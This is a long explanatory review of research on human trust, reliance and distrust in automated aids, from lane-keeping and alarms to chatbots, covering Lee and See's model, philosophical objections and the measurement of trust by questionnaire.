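# Trust, reliance and distrust in automated aids, from alarms and autopilots to AI assistants

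## What trust, reliance, delegation and distrust mean when the other party is a machine

An automated aid is a machine that gathers information, gives advice, raises alarms or carries out part of a task for a person. Smoke detectors, autopilots, spelling checkers and chatbots are all automated aids. None of them works perfectly, so anyone who uses one has to decide how far to go along with it. Some people leave work to a machine that cannot do it, while others ignore a machine that does the job better than they do. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have investigated both errors since the 1980s, and trust is a large part of their explanation.

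In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a belief about a machine, a feeling towards it, or the act of leaving something to it, but researchers distinguish between these meanings.

### One driver and one lane-keeping system

An aid's reliability is how often it is right, or does its job, under stated conditions. For example, a car's lane-keeping system finds the painted lines with a camera and steers to stay between them. If it holds the lane on 999 bends in 1,000 where the paint is fresh, and on 900 in 1,000 where the paint has worn away, those figures are its reliability under each condition. They depend on the car and the road, and are the same whoever is driving.

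The driver may trust the system to cope with the next bend or doubt that it will, perhaps because of last week's drive or something a friend told her. She may keep her hands on the wheel or look at her phone. Her trust, her behaviour and the system's reliability can each change without the others changing. A software update can make the system more reliable overnight, but if nobody tells her, her trust won't change. One frightening swerve can destroy her trust even though the system works as well as before.

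Trustworthiness refers to the properties of an aid that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. These include reliability and, in a lane-keeping system, a clear signal when the camera can no longer detect the lane lines.

### Trust as an attitude

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) provides the usual starting definition of trust, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine.

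Trust requires both uncertainty and vulnerability. If the driver were certain that the system would steer safely through the next bend, she would not need to trust it. Vulnerability means that she stands to lose something if it fails. Someone who tries the same software in a video game loses nothing when the car leaves the road, so it hardly matters how much that person trusts it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) write in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that without uncertainty or risk, what remains is certainty and control. Experimenters therefore give their participants a stake, such as a performance bonus or a simulated attack on a convoy whose route the participant has planned with an automated aid.

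Not everyone defines trust as an attitude. The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. Other writers have used the word for the risky act itself. Lee and See sorted these definitions with a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The driver believes that the system has handled every bend so far, feels comfortable leaving the steering to it, intends to switch it on at the next junction, and then does so. Her trust is the feeling of comfort, and her reliance is the actual use of the system. She may trust the system without relying on it, because she runs out of time to switch it on or decides that it isn't worth the bother.

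Some philosophers object that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. On their account, trust leaves a person open to betrayal, and an object cannot betray anyone because it does not understand that people are vulnerable. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their output, reports this objection and a compromise, which is to speak of trust only where people attribute intentions to the machine. The objection has some force as a point about the word "trust", but it does not affect what human factors researchers measure. A driver can expect a good or bad result from her car, and have a great deal at stake, without believing that the car has good intentions.

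Calibration is the match between a person's trust in an aid and what the aid can do. Overtrust is more trust than the aid's capability warrants, as when the driver feels as safe on worn lane markings as on fresh ones. Undertrust is less trust than the aid's capability warrants, as when she feels uneasy about the system on a freshly painted motorway. Trust can also be more or less specific. Because the system works better on some roads than on others, a driver with one general opinion of it will be wrong on some roads, even if that opinion is sensible on average.

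Distrust is the expectation that an aid will fail or mislead: the driver grips the wheel because she thinks the car will drift. Lee and See used the word for any trust that falls short of capability, but the two ideas differ. Distrust of a bad system is perfectly well calibrated. (Researchers dispute whether distrust is simply the low end of trust or a separate attitude that can exist alongside it.)

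### Words for what people do

The rest of the vocabulary concerns conduct, and the same car can illustrate it.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Acting on an aid's output or leaving work to it; some studies say "dependence" | The driver lets the system steer through a bend |
| Compliance | Acting when an aid raises an alarm | A lane-departure buzzer sounds and she steers back |
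| Delegation | Handing an aid a task together with the authority to carry it out, with or without later checks | She presses a button and the car parks itself |
| Overreliance | Following an aid when it is wrong | The system follows an old line towards a barrier and she lets it |
| Underreliance | Rejecting an aid when it is right | She overrides a correct steering movement |
| Appropriate reliance | Following an aid when it is right and not when it is wrong, as nearly as the available information allows | She lets it steer on the motorway and takes over at roadworks |
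| Complacency | Monitoring an aid less closely than its failure rate warrants | She reads messages on a road with worn paint |
| Automation bias | Using an aid's output in place of one's own search for information | She takes the speed limit from the dashboard and misses a temporary sign |

In research on alarms, "reliance" has a narrower sense that goes back to Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is responding to an alarm when it sounds, and reliance is staying passive while the alarm is silent, on the assumption that all is well. The two can change independently. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues reported in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (2016) that frequent false alarms make people slower to comply, whereas dangers the alarm misses make them watch for themselves and so rely less.

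A driver can rely on a system by not interfering with it, but to delegate, she has to give up control of a task she could have done herself. Kohn and colleagues therefore treated delegation as a stronger sign of trust than reliance, and counted taking back control or double-checking the aid's work as signs of distrust.

Complacency and automation bias overlap, but researchers studied them separately for years until the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) brought them together. Complacency is a lapse in watching the machine, while automation bias is a shortcut in reaching a decision that can lead a person to miss problems the aid missed or repeat the aid's mistakes.

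Overreliance is an awkward term because it can be applied to people who were only unlucky. Suppose an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, a person working alone is right in 80, and she cannot tell which of the aid's answers are wrong. Her best policy is to follow it every time. She will then accept ten wrong answers, and a researcher who scores case by case will record ten instances of overreliance. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, instead starts from what a rational decision maker would do, which is to rely on the aid when that brings the best expected result and otherwise ignore it. By this standard, the same person has made no mistake. Both standards remain in use, so a rate of overreliance means little unless the reader knows which one was applied.

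### When trust and reliance come apart

People mostly use the machines they trust and avoid the ones they don't, but exceptions are common enough that nobody can safely infer whether people trust a machine from whether they use it.

People sometimes rely on a machine they do not trust because they have no better option. In a series of experiments from the early 1990s, participants ran a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice and could control parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. *Understanding Is Key* (2018) reports that when faults made the plant too hard to manage by hand, participants used the automation despite its low reliability. Similarly, a tired driver may leave lane-keeping on, even though she does not trust it, because she is afraid of nodding off.

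Conversely, people may think well of a machine and still do the job themselves. Drnec and colleagues cited participants who reported high trust in automation and then chose manual control. The studies that Dzindolet and colleagues described are harder to interpret. Students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They saw an automated detector's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials, and they had to choose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's. Even among students who had learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81% chose their own.

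When participants in one of these experiments explained their choice in writing, only 23% said that they trusted the aid less than themselves. This suggests that low trust was not the only reason, and a preference for doing one's own work, or for standing by one's own answers, would produce the same choice. Some of the others may still have distrusted the aid, since people leave things out when they justify themselves.

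Studies of trust in machines can seem to disagree when some measure an attitude and others measure behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues compared two experiments that both set out to measure trust in an AI system. Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and measured trust as the share of cases in which participants followed the machine's prediction. Explanations raised that share. Cheng and co-workers showed people the inner workings of an algorithm for university admissions and measured trust with a questionnaire, but the scores did not change. These results may not conflict, because Lai and Tan measured reliance. A more direct way to observe reliance is the judge-advisor design, in which a person answers a question, sees advice and may then revise the answer. The size of the revision shows how much the advice counted, but not why.

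### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Human factors researchers also use a set of terms from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) to describe how automation goes wrong, and these terms cover people other than the operator. Use is the neutral term for an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, including the monitoring failures and biased decisions that result. It doesn't imply malice here, although in discussions of AI policy it usually means using a system to do harm. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See gave the example of paper mills where operators rejected the automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

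Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a function, or install the automated system, without due regard for how it affects the performance of the people who must work with it. The operator's job then consists of whatever the engineers could not automate. A carmaker arguably does this when it automates the steering and leaves the driver to watch an empty road for three hours, ready to act within a second.

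Misuse and disuse are things that operators do, but they aren't always the operators' fault, because Parasuraman and Riley also argued that abuse, which others do to operators, promotes both. Their account of false alarms shows how. A collision warning can sound in 99% of dangerous moments and only 1% of safe ones, yet still be wrong most of the times it sounds, because danger is rare. If one moment in 1,000 is dangerous, then 100,000 moments will include 100 dangerous ones, of which the system catches 99, and 99,900 safe ones, in 999 of which it sounds anyway. The driver hears about ten false warnings for every true one and eventually stops listening. An investigator could fairly call that disuse, but it began with a designer who chose the threshold without considering how rare the danger is.

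### Chatbots and AI agents

A large language model (LLM), the basis of chatbots, is an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language. An AI agent also takes actions with tools, such as running code or sending email. Researchers apply the older vocabulary to both. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with LLMs, still defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavioural choice, and the two do not always match. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students voiced low trust in AI, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. They voiced high trust in human experts but relied on them little. The AI was easy to reach, and students could ask it things anonymously.

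These definitions fit chatbots imperfectly, however, partly because a chatbot's tasks are more open-ended than those of an alarm or an autopilot. A lane-keeping system has one job, and anyone can see whether the car is still in its lane. People ask a chatbot for recipes, legal arguments and explanations of their symptoms, and many of these requests have no single right answer against which to score overreliance. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) points out that appropriate reliance is hard to define and score even for health questions, where mistakes can do serious harm.

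A chatbot's false statements can also read as fluently as its true ones. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), the tendency of LLMs to generate plausible falsehoods makes overreliance more likely. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argued in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that model characteristics, product design and user biases together raise concerns particular to LLMs.

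A chatbot has no single level of reliability for a user's trust to match. An engineer can test lane-keeping on given roads and publish a figure, but a chatbot's error rate varies with the subject, the wording of the question and the version of the model. Someone who has watched a chatbot write excellent code has learned little about whether it will get a drug dose right. A claim that someone overtrusts a chatbot is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task.

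Delegation becomes central when the AI system is an agent. A common current definition of overreliance, which appears in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), covers handing a decision to an AI system when that is inappropriate, as well as accepting its wrong answers. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose agent, explains why including delegation matters. When an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user has to judge both whether the result is correct and whether the agent should have acted at all. For example, an agent might send an accurate, polite email that the user never wanted to send.

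## How theories explain the growth of trust and its effect on reliance

If trust is an attitude, a theory of it must still explain where it comes from, how fast it changes and when it leads someone to use a machine. The first theorists of trust in automation drew their answers from research on trust between people. Later theorists have argued about how much of that research applies to machines.

### Couples, colleagues and controllers

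Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, place a 1987 model by Muir near the start of research on calibrated trust in machines. Muir started from Rempel, Holmes and Zanna's account of close relationships, in which partners first find each other predictable, then dependable, and finally have faith in each other. Muir argued in 1987 and again in 1994 that trust in automation grows in similar stages. An operator would first learn that a pump controller holds its set rate, and only much later expect it to cope with conditions she had never seen.

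Muir and Moray found the opposite order in 1996. According to Lee and See, faith mattered early for the operators in that study, followed by dependability and then predictability. Unlike most couples, the operators started with a written description, which told them what the automation was for and gave them grounds for faith before they had seen it do anything.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 account of trust in organisations bases trust on judgements of the other person, with no fixed stages. A manager deciding whether to let a new accountant run the payroll, for example, judges his ability (whether he can do the work), his benevolence (whether he wishes her well) and his integrity (whether he keeps to principles she accepts). These judgements, together with her general propensity to trust people, determine how willing she is to make herself vulnerable to him, whether or not she can monitor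 him. She acts on that willingness only if it exceeds the risk she perceives. Under this model, she may therefore hand him the petty cash but withhold the payroll, even though her opinion of him is the same in both cases.

The obvious counterpart of ability in a machine is performance. Benevolence and integrity are harder to transfer; a thermostat, for example, has no goodwill toward its user. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) describes attempts to map all three onto AI, and notes that they have uniquely human implications in Mayer and colleagues' original sense.

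### What Lee and See's model adds

Lee and See replaced these personal qualities with three kinds of information about the automation. Performance is what the automation does, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. Purpose takes the place of benevolence because the intentions belong to the designers, not the automation.

A clerk who uses a machine to read addresses on parcels has three kinds of information about it. She has seen it misread 20 of the last 1,000 typed labels (performance). She knows that it compares each address with a list of real streets (process) and that the manufacturer intended it for typed labels, not handwritten ones (purpose). She can also infer one kind from another, for instance by guessing from its mistakes how it works.

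Lee and See expected trust to be sturdier when it had several of these supports than when it had only one. A clerk who knows only the error count has little reason to keep trusting the reader after a morning of many errors, whereas one who knows that dust on the lens causes errors can clean it and carry on. The same scheme accounts for Muir and Moray's result, because trust starts from whichever information arrives first. It also fits the finding that a small fault with unpredictable results hurt trust more than a large constant one, which would be odd if people tracked only the size of errors. The clerk can allow for a constant fault, such as the reader always dropping the last digit of the house number.

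People turn information into trust in three ways. One is analytic, in which the clerk works out what she stands to gain and lose. If a misread parcel costs £5 to redirect and the label reader misreads 2% of typed labels, errors cost 10p per parcel on average. If checking a label by hand costs 15p, she should not check typed ones. Lee and See doubted that people often reason like this, but the calculation shows what they ought to conclude.

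The analogical route to trust relies on categories, rules and reputation, as when people trust an engineer they have never met because of the training engineers receive. In one experiment, false alarms slowed people's responses, but gossip that understated how often they occurred counteracted the effect.

Lee and See gave the most weight to the affective route, or feeling. They argued that feelings shape how people select and interpret information more than analysis shapes feelings. Some of their evidence came from a gambling task in which healthy players showed a bodily stress response to risky choices before they could say which choices were risky. This supports a role for emotion in decisions generally, but it is only limited evidence about trust in machines. Zuboff's factory interviews are more relevant. One operator had judged a boiler by its sounds, smells and the colour of the fire,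 and felt uncomfortable when a computer system took him away from them.

### The loop from trust to reliance and back

In Lee and See's model, a person's intention to rely on a machine depends on her trust in it, her workload, the risk she perceives, the effort of switching the machine on and her confidence in her own skill. If time allows, she acts on that intention. She then sees how the machine behaves, and this changes her trust.

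This loop can turn small differences into large ones. Suppose the parcel reader gets 80 of 100 handwritten labels right, and two clerks will each use it for handwriting only if they expect it to get at least 70 right. One expects 72 and the other 68. The first clerk uses the reader, sees how well it does and comes to expect 80. The second sorts by hand, learns nothing about the reader and still expects 68. The gap between them grows from 4 points to 12, although neither has reasoned badly. Lee and See used this kind of feedback to explain why people often settle into fully automatic or fully manual control.

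How far the two clerks come to differ depends on whether they can observe the machine's work without relying on it. If the reader displayed its answer while the second clerk sorted by hand, she could discover her mistake. But a pump controller does nothing observable until someone hands over the pump. Lee and See suggested this as one reason why trust does not fully recover after engineers repair a fault. People may also watch a highly trusted machine less, and so go on trusting it through faults they never notice.

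Trust also has inertia. Lee and Moray modelled its changes over time with a first-order differential equation, of which the simplest form is

dT/dt = (C − T) / τ

Here T is trust, C is the level of trust that the machine's current behaviour supports, and the time constant τ sets how quickly T catches up with C. If a worn lens cuts the reader's success on typed labels from 98 in 100 to 58, and τ is two days, a clerk who expected 98 will expect about 73 after two days and 63 after four. Most of the adjustment comes early, but she overtrusts the reader for several days. Lee and Moray's time-series equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance.

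### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust can fail to match a machine's capability in several ways. In this example, the depot receives equal numbers of three kinds of label, and the figures show how many labels out of 100 are read correctly.

| Label | What the reader achieves | What Ana expects | What Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 98 | 88 | 79 |
| Handwritten | 80 | 70 | 76 |
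| Smudged | 50 | 40 | 73 |

Ana's calibration is poor, because she undertrusts the reader by 10 points on every kind of label. Her resolution, which is how finely her trust distinguishes between levels of capability, is perfect, because her expectations span the same 48 points as the reader's results. Ben's average expectation is exactly right, at 76, but his expectations span only 6 points. Since he expects much the same of all three kinds, he is likely to treat them alike, and will either check typed labels that need no checking or accept smudged ones that should be checked. Ana would be easier to help, since raising all her expectations by 10 points would correct them.

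Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions. Suppose the machine also weighs parcels and gets 99 weights in 100 right. A clerk who expects the whole machine to be right 90% of the time undertrusts the scale by 9 percentage points and overtrusts the machine's handwriting recognition by 10. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes over time. Suppose that on one day in 20, dust cuts the reader's success on typed labels from 98% to 60%. A clerk who expects the long-run average of 96% every day is only 2 points too low on 19 of those days but 36 points too high on the other. In the equation above, a long time constant means low temporal specificity.

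These calculations put trust and capability on the same scale, as Lee and See's diagram does, but real measurements seldom allow this. A trust rating of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular success rate, so researchers can more easily tell whether ratings rise and fall with capability than whether they are too high.

Lee himself came to think the field had concentrated too much on calibration. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) argued that this approach neglects the relational side of working with increasingly capable automation.

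### Differences between people and situations

Two people with the same machine and the same record of its performance may still trust it differently. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed 127 studies published between 2002 and 2013 and sorted this variation into three layers. Dispositional trust, a concept adapted from Mayer and colleagues' idea of propensity, is a person's tendency to trust automation regardless of the system. Situational trust depends on the setting and the person's state at the time. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system.

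Culture and age belong to the first layer. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) cites findings that Mexicans were more likely than Americans to trust automated decision aids, and that older adults' trust was better calibrated. Learned trust can begin before first use. According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), a system's good reputation may raise a user's initial trust, while the user's expertise in the automated task may lower it.

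People with trusting dispositions may detect more of a machine's failures than less trusting people do. Lee and See discussed an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggested, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine.

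Hoff and Bashir also held that environmental conditions alter how strongly trust affects reliance. An operator with a heavy workload, for example, is likely to use an aid she does not trust. Lee and See's account implies that trust should also have little effect when there is no time to engage the machine, when setting it up takes more effort than it saves, or when fixed procedures already determine what to do. Trust should matter most when a machine is too complex to understand fully and nobody has written a rule for the situation.

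### How risk turns an attitude into an intention

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, whereas Mayer and colleagues define it as a willingness, or intention. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen argue in *Trust Us* (2024) that the two accounts use the same word for successive steps. A driver, for example, judges how well her navigation system will serve her and what will happen if she ignores it. She then weighs one judgment against the other and decides whether to follow the system. Wisniewski and colleagues call the first judgment perceived trustworthiness and the second perceived risk. They use "risk" more broadly than usual, to include everything she expects from doing without the system, good or bad.

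Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee a good decision. Suppose a navigation system's route gets a driver to work on time on 80 days in 100, and her usual road does so on 90. She knows the system's figure but thinks her own road manages only 70, so she follows the system and is late more often than she would be on her usual road. Her trust is well calibrated by Lee and See's standard, because it matches the system's capability, but her decision to trust the system is inappropriate by Wisniewski and colleagues' standard. A better estimate of the system's accuracy would not correct her mistake, which is about her own road.

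Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that people who say they trust an AI system may still not use it if they see using it as highly risky.

### The philosophers' objection

All these models rest on the assumption that a person can trust a machine, which many philosophers deny. Annette Baier, whose 1986 essay is the usual source, distinguished relying on someone's goodwill from relying on their dependable habits. Her example was Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, she remarked, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed their trust (quoted in Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, *Honesty and Its Limits*, 2026).

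Others propose different conditions for trust. Russell Hardin holds that people who trust must believe that the other party's interests include their own, while Katherine Hawley holds that they must believe that the other party has a commitment to do the thing in question. A machine seems to meet none of these conditions. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that an AI system, unlike a clinician, has no goodwill towards patients and no motive to act in their interests. Some critics therefore call talk of trusting AI a category mistake. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) adds the practical concern that calling AI "trustworthy" encourages people to think of it as human.

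The philosophers' "mere reliance" is easy to confuse with "reliance without trust", an expression from empirical research. In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024) use that expression to mean that someone uses a system while trusting it little or not at all. Someone who merely relies on a thing, however, can be fully confident in it. A climber whose life depends on a rope merely relies on it, in Baier's sense, even if she is sure it will hold.

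Motives can matter even to someone who only wants a good result. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) recounts an example from the philosopher Mark Ryan, in which a sexist boss has done nothing inappropriate to his current female employees. If trust were only prediction from past behaviour, they could trust him, but Ryan thinks they could at most call him reliable. The example is persuasive, though partly for a reason that Lee and See could accept, because the boss's attitudes are grounds for expecting worse behaviour when circumstances change. Knowing a machine's process and purpose can similarly warn its user that it may perform worse in new circumstances.

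### Replies, and trust as a contract

One reply is that the trust is ultimately in the people behind the technology. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) proposes that users rely on the technology and trust its supplier. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly allows that trust in an assistant may derive from trust in its developers or testers. This reply concedes most of the objection. It also fits many cases badly, since a clerk may trust a parcel reader without knowing who made it.

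Another reply is that people can trust something without attributing goodwill to it. *Contextual Trust* (2023) draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who holds that people trust in order to extend what they can do. When an object that someone has built into her life fails, it can feel more like losing a limb than breaking a gadget. Simion and Kelp keep the idea of obligation but extend it to artefacts, arguing that an artefact's function brings norms with it, so a parcel reader ought to read parcels. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues are unconvinced that a tool can have commitments in the relevant sense, and the "ought" here does seem to express an expectation, as in "the kettle ought to have boiled by now", rather than an obligation.

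Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give the definition of trust that is most useful to experimenters. A person trusts an AI model to keep a contract if she believes it can do so and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. The contract must be explicit, and might concern accuracy, privacy or equal treatment of applicants. A bank's loan officer may trust a credit-scoring model on one of these and distrust it on another.

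Stating the contract sometimes shows that trust is justified when an overall score suggests it is not. Suppose a credit model is correct for half of all applicants, which is no better than chance. An explanation then shows that it is correct for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed applicants, two groups of equal size. The loan officer now has good reason to trust it with salaried applicants, although its overall accuracy has not changed.

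Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Trust can be calibrated without being warranted. For example, a user might expect a model to be right 90% of the time because the screen looks expensive, and happen to be correct. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), philosophers similarly describe trust that is at the right level by chance as well-grounded but unjustified.

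The contract account concedes much to Baier. Jacovi and colleagues accept that AI has no real intent, and the obligation in their contract falls on the developer. They also use "trust" only when users attribute intent to the AI, and otherwise call it reliance. A philosopher could fairly say that the user relies on the machine, trusts its makers and wrongly believes the machine has intentions.

### Whether the dispute changes any measurement

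Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing how well the model works, and measuring it again. If users rate their trust at 6 out of 7 when the model is right 90% of the time, and still at 6 after the experimenter cuts this to 60%, their rating depended on something other than its accuracy. The ratings would be the same if the experimenter called them "confidence in the machine", so the choice of term matters less to this test than how slowly trust changes. If trust takes days to adjust to a fault, a second measurement ten minutes later will make warranted trust look unwarranted.

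The dispute does matter when it is about what people believe about machines. If users attribute motives to an AI system, their trust should change with evidence about those motives, even when its performance stays the same. Everett and colleagues report that in pooled results from many studies, trust in AI depended on whether people saw it as benevolent and rule-following, as well as on how well it performed. They also cite a survey in which people found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This shows that people don't treat AI as just another object, though it doesn't show that they are right about it.

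Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan isolated the effect of such beliefs in an experiment. Participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant could delegate control of a pump. Some thought they were delegating to an automatic controller and others to a human colleague, but the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust fell quickly in both groups when the pump's performance declined. Delegation also depended on how participants thought others saw them, but only when they believed they were delegating to a colleague. Trust predicted delegation more strongly when participants knew they were dealing with a machine.

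The philosophers' point matters most when researchers borrow a measure from studies of human trust. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return, and the sum sent measures trust. Some researchers have put an AI in the second player's seat. But Everett and colleagues point out that an AI system is unlikely to value money as a person does. A player who sends little may doubt that the AI will return a fair share, or may see no point in paying a program.

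## Questionnaires: what they measure and whether the scores predict behaviour

Researchers who define trust as an attitude usually measure it by asking people to rate statements about a machine. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Kohn and colleagues counted 30 scales, as well as many questions that researchers had written for a single study. The scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 is by far the most common.

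### How Jian, Bisantz and Drury made their scale

Jian and colleagues began with words that describe trust and distrust. Participants rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust on seven-point scales, for trust in general, trust between people, and trust between people and automated systems. A cluster analysis, which groups words with similar ratings, gave a trust cluster and a distrust cluster, and Jian and colleagues used these to write 12 statements.

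The first five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven mostly express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system". Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

In the word ratings, trust and distrust had a correlation of about −.95. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in perfect step, 0 means they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 means that one falls in perfect step as the other rises.) Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. Their scoring rule therefore reverses the distrust answers, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and combines all 12 answers into one score.

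That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the participants rated words rather than machines. "Honest" and "deceitful" are opposite in meaning, but someone may find a machine dependable and still be wary of it.

### What the single score hides

Suppose two people fill in the scale about the same chatbot. Carla has used it for a year. It writes excellent letters, but she has caught it inventing references several times. Dev first opened it this morning.

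| | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trust statements | 6 on each | 3 on each |
| Five distrust statements | 6 on each | 2 on four, 1 on the other |
| Distrust answers after reversal | 2 on each | 6 on four, 7 on the other |
| Total of all 12 | 52 | 52 |
| Average | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Both score slightly above the midpoint of 4, so a researcher who saw only the averages would call them both moderately trusting. But Carla has strong opinions and Dev has hardly any. She will probably send the letters and check the references, while nobody could guess what he will do. Averaging trust and distrust separately would show the difference, because Carla scores 6 on both, while Dev scores 3 for trust and 1.8 for distrust.

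Scharowski and colleagues describe chatbot users much like these, using a scheme by the organisational researcher Roy Lewicki and co-workers in which trust and distrust can each be high or low. Scharowski's team considers Carla's combination the best for a chatbot that does some tasks well and others badly.

A simpler explanation of Carla's answers, however, is that she trusts the chatbot with letters and distrusts it with references. She can't express this on the scale because every statement is about the system as a whole. If she could fill it in separately for each task, she might score high on trust and low on distrust for letters, and the reverse for references, in which case one dimension would be enough to describe her answers.

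### The evidence for two factors

Factor analysis uses the correlations between answers to test how many underlying attitudes they reflect. If the answers to all 12 of Jian's statements reflect one attitude, the reverse-scored distrust answers should correlate with the trust answers about as strongly as the trust answers correlate with one another.

In two analyses, answers to trust questionnaires were better described by two related factors, trust and distrust, than by one. Spain, Bustamante and Bliss (2008) studied 60 students who did a monitoring task with an automated aid. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, analysed 503 questionnaires from six US Army studies, in which 91 participants had worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulated environment.

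Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 1,485 US residents. Each participant watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and filled in the scale after each. One of the two systems worked well and the other failed. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one's answers included that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The bad car approached a pedestrian at a crossing without seeming to slow down.

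The scores differed greatly between the two chatbots. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and average distrust was 2.31 and 4.81. A model with one factor fitted the answers poorly, and a model with two fitted clearly better. One standard measure of misfit, which should be below .06, fell from .157 to .103, so by that measure the two-factor model still doesn't describe the answers well. A measure of good fit, which should be at least .95, rose from .887 to .952. Trust and distrust correlated at −.70. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to average the two sets of statements separately and never to reverse the distrust answers.

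*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), by an Australian team, gives different advice. The team also found two factors, but considered the single score acceptable because answers to all 12 statements were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was about .94, where 1 is the maximum). This argument is weak because a long questionnaire made of two strongly related halves will also have a high alpha, even if the halves measure different attitudes.

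The same team cut the scale to the three statements that performed best, because stopping people to rate 12 disrupts the work that researchers want to observe. Respondents rate how far they feel confident in the assistant, consider it reliable and think they can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 participants, the short version separated good assistants from bad ones, as the full version did. It also detected lapses of integrity, although none of the three statements mentions integrity. But it contains no distrust statements, so Carla would score 6 out of 7 on it despite her doubts about the references.

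### Separate attitude or artefact of wording

In Jian's scale, every statement about trust is worded positively and every statement about distrust is worded negatively. If a factor analysis puts the two sets of statements into separate factors, it therefore cannot show whether the second factor is distrust or just negative wording.

Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, explain how wording alone could make trust and distrust items form separate factors. Some respondents settle into a pattern after a few statements and stop reading, so they give a 5 to both "deceptive" and "dependable". Others read carefully but have no strong opinion, and mildly agree with both. Either habit weakens the link between answers to the trust items and answers to the distrust items. Scharowski and Perrig cite a finding by Schmitt and Stults that the factors can be distorted if just 10% of respondents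 are careless. Something similar seems to have happened with the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire about how easy a product is to use. Its positively and negatively worded items formed separate factors, and Lewis and Sauro recommended ignoring the split because no theory of usability gave it any meaning.

Schoorman, Mayer and Davis, who had proposed the organisational model of trust in 1995, thought the same about distrust. They argued that if distrust is the opposite of trust, there is little to gain from treating it separately, and that researchers who claimed to measure distrust had only reversed their measures of trust.

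Researchers who treat distrust as separate from trust have a theory to support them, which usability researchers lacked. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that trust and distrust are two ways of coping with uncertainty. A person who trusts stops thinking about what might go wrong and takes the risk, while a person who distrusts concentrates on what might go wrong and takes precautions. Lewicki and co-workers added that the two involve different emotions, such as hope and confidence for trust, and fear and suspicion for distrust. Someone with no hopes of a machine may therefore have no fear of it either. This is plausible, and Visser, Peters and colleagues favour treating distrust separately, but they acknowledge in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) that researchers have seldom tested the idea and that much of the literature only repeats common-sense assumptions.

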